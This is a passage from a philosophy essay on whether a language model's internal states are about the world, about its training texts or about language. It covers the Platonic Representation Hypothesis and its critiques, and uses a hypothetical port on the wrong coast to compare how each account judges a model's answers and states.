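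The argument about fragments applies to a model's inputs and outputs but not to its internal states. Researchers usually probe the activations at the last token of a name, where the network has had a chance to combine the pieces. The argument about training data is also weaker than it seems. A weather model learns from weather station records, but people take it to be a model of the weather rather than of the records. The label "language model" is even weaker evidence, since many companies that use it also sell their products as a way to get answers about the world. Ruyant calls that an invitation to misuse, but if established practice helps set the norms for using a model, enough such use could change them.

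Ruyant may still be right about what the model represents *for its users*, just as the rock hanging from a tree represents the weather for anyone who follows the sign. Shea asks what a state does within the system, and that question can have a different answer. A chatbot might be a tool for producing text and still contain states about places.

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, also begin with scientific models, but they set a low standard for them. A model can represent something even if it simplifies it, leaves out its causes and includes features that correspond to nothing. Astronomy that wrongly placed the Earth at the centre still predicted the planets' positions well. By this standard, a language model is a good model of the texts it learned from. The researcher Csaba Veres thinks "corpus model" would be a more accurate name, since a corpus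 is a body of text.

Ladyman and Nefdt think language models are decent models of language learning, because they produce fluent text without strong built-in assumptions about grammar, although they need far more text than a person could encounter in several lifetimes. More cautiously, Ladyman and Nefdt also count them as models of language itself, meaning the patterns that determine which sentences people could write as well as those they have written. In one study they cite, Kallini and colleagues altered English sentences to follow rules unlike those of human languages, and a small version of GPT-2 struggled to learn those rules.

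They argue that the structure of a corpus cannot be wholly independent of the structure of language, so a model of one is to some extent a model of the other. Although they do not pursue this, the same reasoning extends to the world, because a corpus is not independent of the world either. They point out that physicists fit models to telescope data and rightly regard the results as models of the universe. By this generous standard, a language model represents texts, language and the world, each in part. That may be true, but it does not settle which of the three a particular internal state is about.

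### Whether networks converge on reality

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they are all approaching a single representation of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, a language model's internal structure would seem to be about the world rather than about text, since networks trained on quite different data develop it too.

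Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a method for comparing the representations of two networks. Suppose one network receives photographs of an orange, a lemon and a lorry, and another receives captions for the same photographs. Researchers calculate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs. If in both networks the activations for the orange and the lemon are similar and those for the lorry are different, the networks' representations are aligned. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rises as models get larger and do better on standard tests, even between image networks and text networks.

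Part of that rise comes from the measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores whether or not they have more in common. For example, if two networks each assign every input a very long list of random numbers, the inputs end up almost equally far apart in both networks, and some measures count this as strong alignment. Reporting only the best match between layers can raise scores further, because networks with more layers offer more pairs to choose from. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 80 layers each offer 6,400.

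To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs, so that one network's representation of an orange might be paired with the other's representation of a lorry, and recorded the scores that arose by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, but remained for measures that compare only which inputs are nearest to each other. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest convergence Aristotelian.

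Two networks can give items the same nearest neighbours but place them at very different distances. Suppose one network places three towns at 0, 1 and 10 kilometres along a road, and another places them at 0, 4 and 10. In both, the first two towns are each other's nearest neighbours and the third town's nearest neighbour is the middle one, but the first two are four times as far apart in the second network. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ranking kinds of agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about one of the strongest kinds, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, which is one of the weakest.

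Landau and Keren use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that even perfect alignment would not show what the networks represent. If a horse seen in poor light triggers the same state as a dog, why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light"? A second network that makes the same mistake would align perfectly with the first, so alignment cannot answer the question. They recommend studying what a state does for the network in particular tasks, as Shea's account requires.

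Their objection does not refute the moderate form of the hypothesis. A network trained only on photographs has no word statistics to copy, so if it groups the same things together as a language model does, the most likely explanation is that both reflect the things people photograph and write about. That is a reason to think the structure comes from the world. But the match does not show that either network represents the world accurately, because both could be wrong in the same way, as two thermometers hanging in the same patch of sun can agree on the wrong air temperature.

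### A town on the wrong coast

Suppose the port of Ellery is on the west coast of an island, but an old guidebook put it on the east coast. Of every 100 training sentences that name the port's coast, 90 follow the guidebook and the other 10 are correct. A model that gives "east" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.47 bits on this word, while one that gives "west" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 3.0 bits. Next-token training therefore favours the false answer. The table applies each account to the two answers.

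| Account | "East" | "West" |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, next-token training only | Success | Failure |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, if training has selected for truth | Error | Correct |
| Ruyant | Not an error about the island, but a possible breach of the makers' norms | The same |
| Ladyman and Nefdt, as a model of the corpus | Accurate, if the model gives it about 90 per cent | Inaccurate, if the model strongly prefers it |
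| Ladyman and Nefdt, as a model of English | Acceptable | Acceptable |

For Ruyant, the person who makes the mistake is the user who sails to the east coast on the strength of the answer.

These verdicts concern what the model writes, and its internal states need to be judged separately because text about Ellery contains more than the guidebook's claim. Residents describe the sun setting over the harbour. Ferry timetables list a twenty-minute trip to an islet off the west coast and a five-hour trip to a lighthouse in the east. A model can predict all of this text if it stores Ellery's position as west and separately learns to write "east" in sentences like the guidebook's. If it stores the position as east, it will wrongly predict sunrises over the harbour and short trips to the lighthouse, unless it memorises each exception. So next-token training can favour both an accurate internal record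 of where the town is and a false sentence about it.

If the state has helped in the past because it matched the positions of places, storing "east" is an error on Shea's account, even though answering "east" is a success. If it has helped only by matching how people use names, it can be wrong about the usage but not about the island. Researchers could test this by changing the stored position from west to east. The state works as a record of location if the predictions about sunsets, ferries and walks all change together, as the legal moves did in Othello, and as a record of usage if only the words that usually accompany "Ellery" change.

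A deflationist can accept the first result and still object, on Shea's own terms, that text mediates the match with the island. The rat has to reach the places on its map, whereas a text-only model never goes to Ellery, and the island affects its success only through what people have written. A cartographer who draws the island from travellers' letters depends on it just as indirectly, and the result is still a map of the island, not of the letters. But the cartographer intends to draw an island, and a defender of worldly content has to show that training can determine what the network represents, as this intention does for the map.
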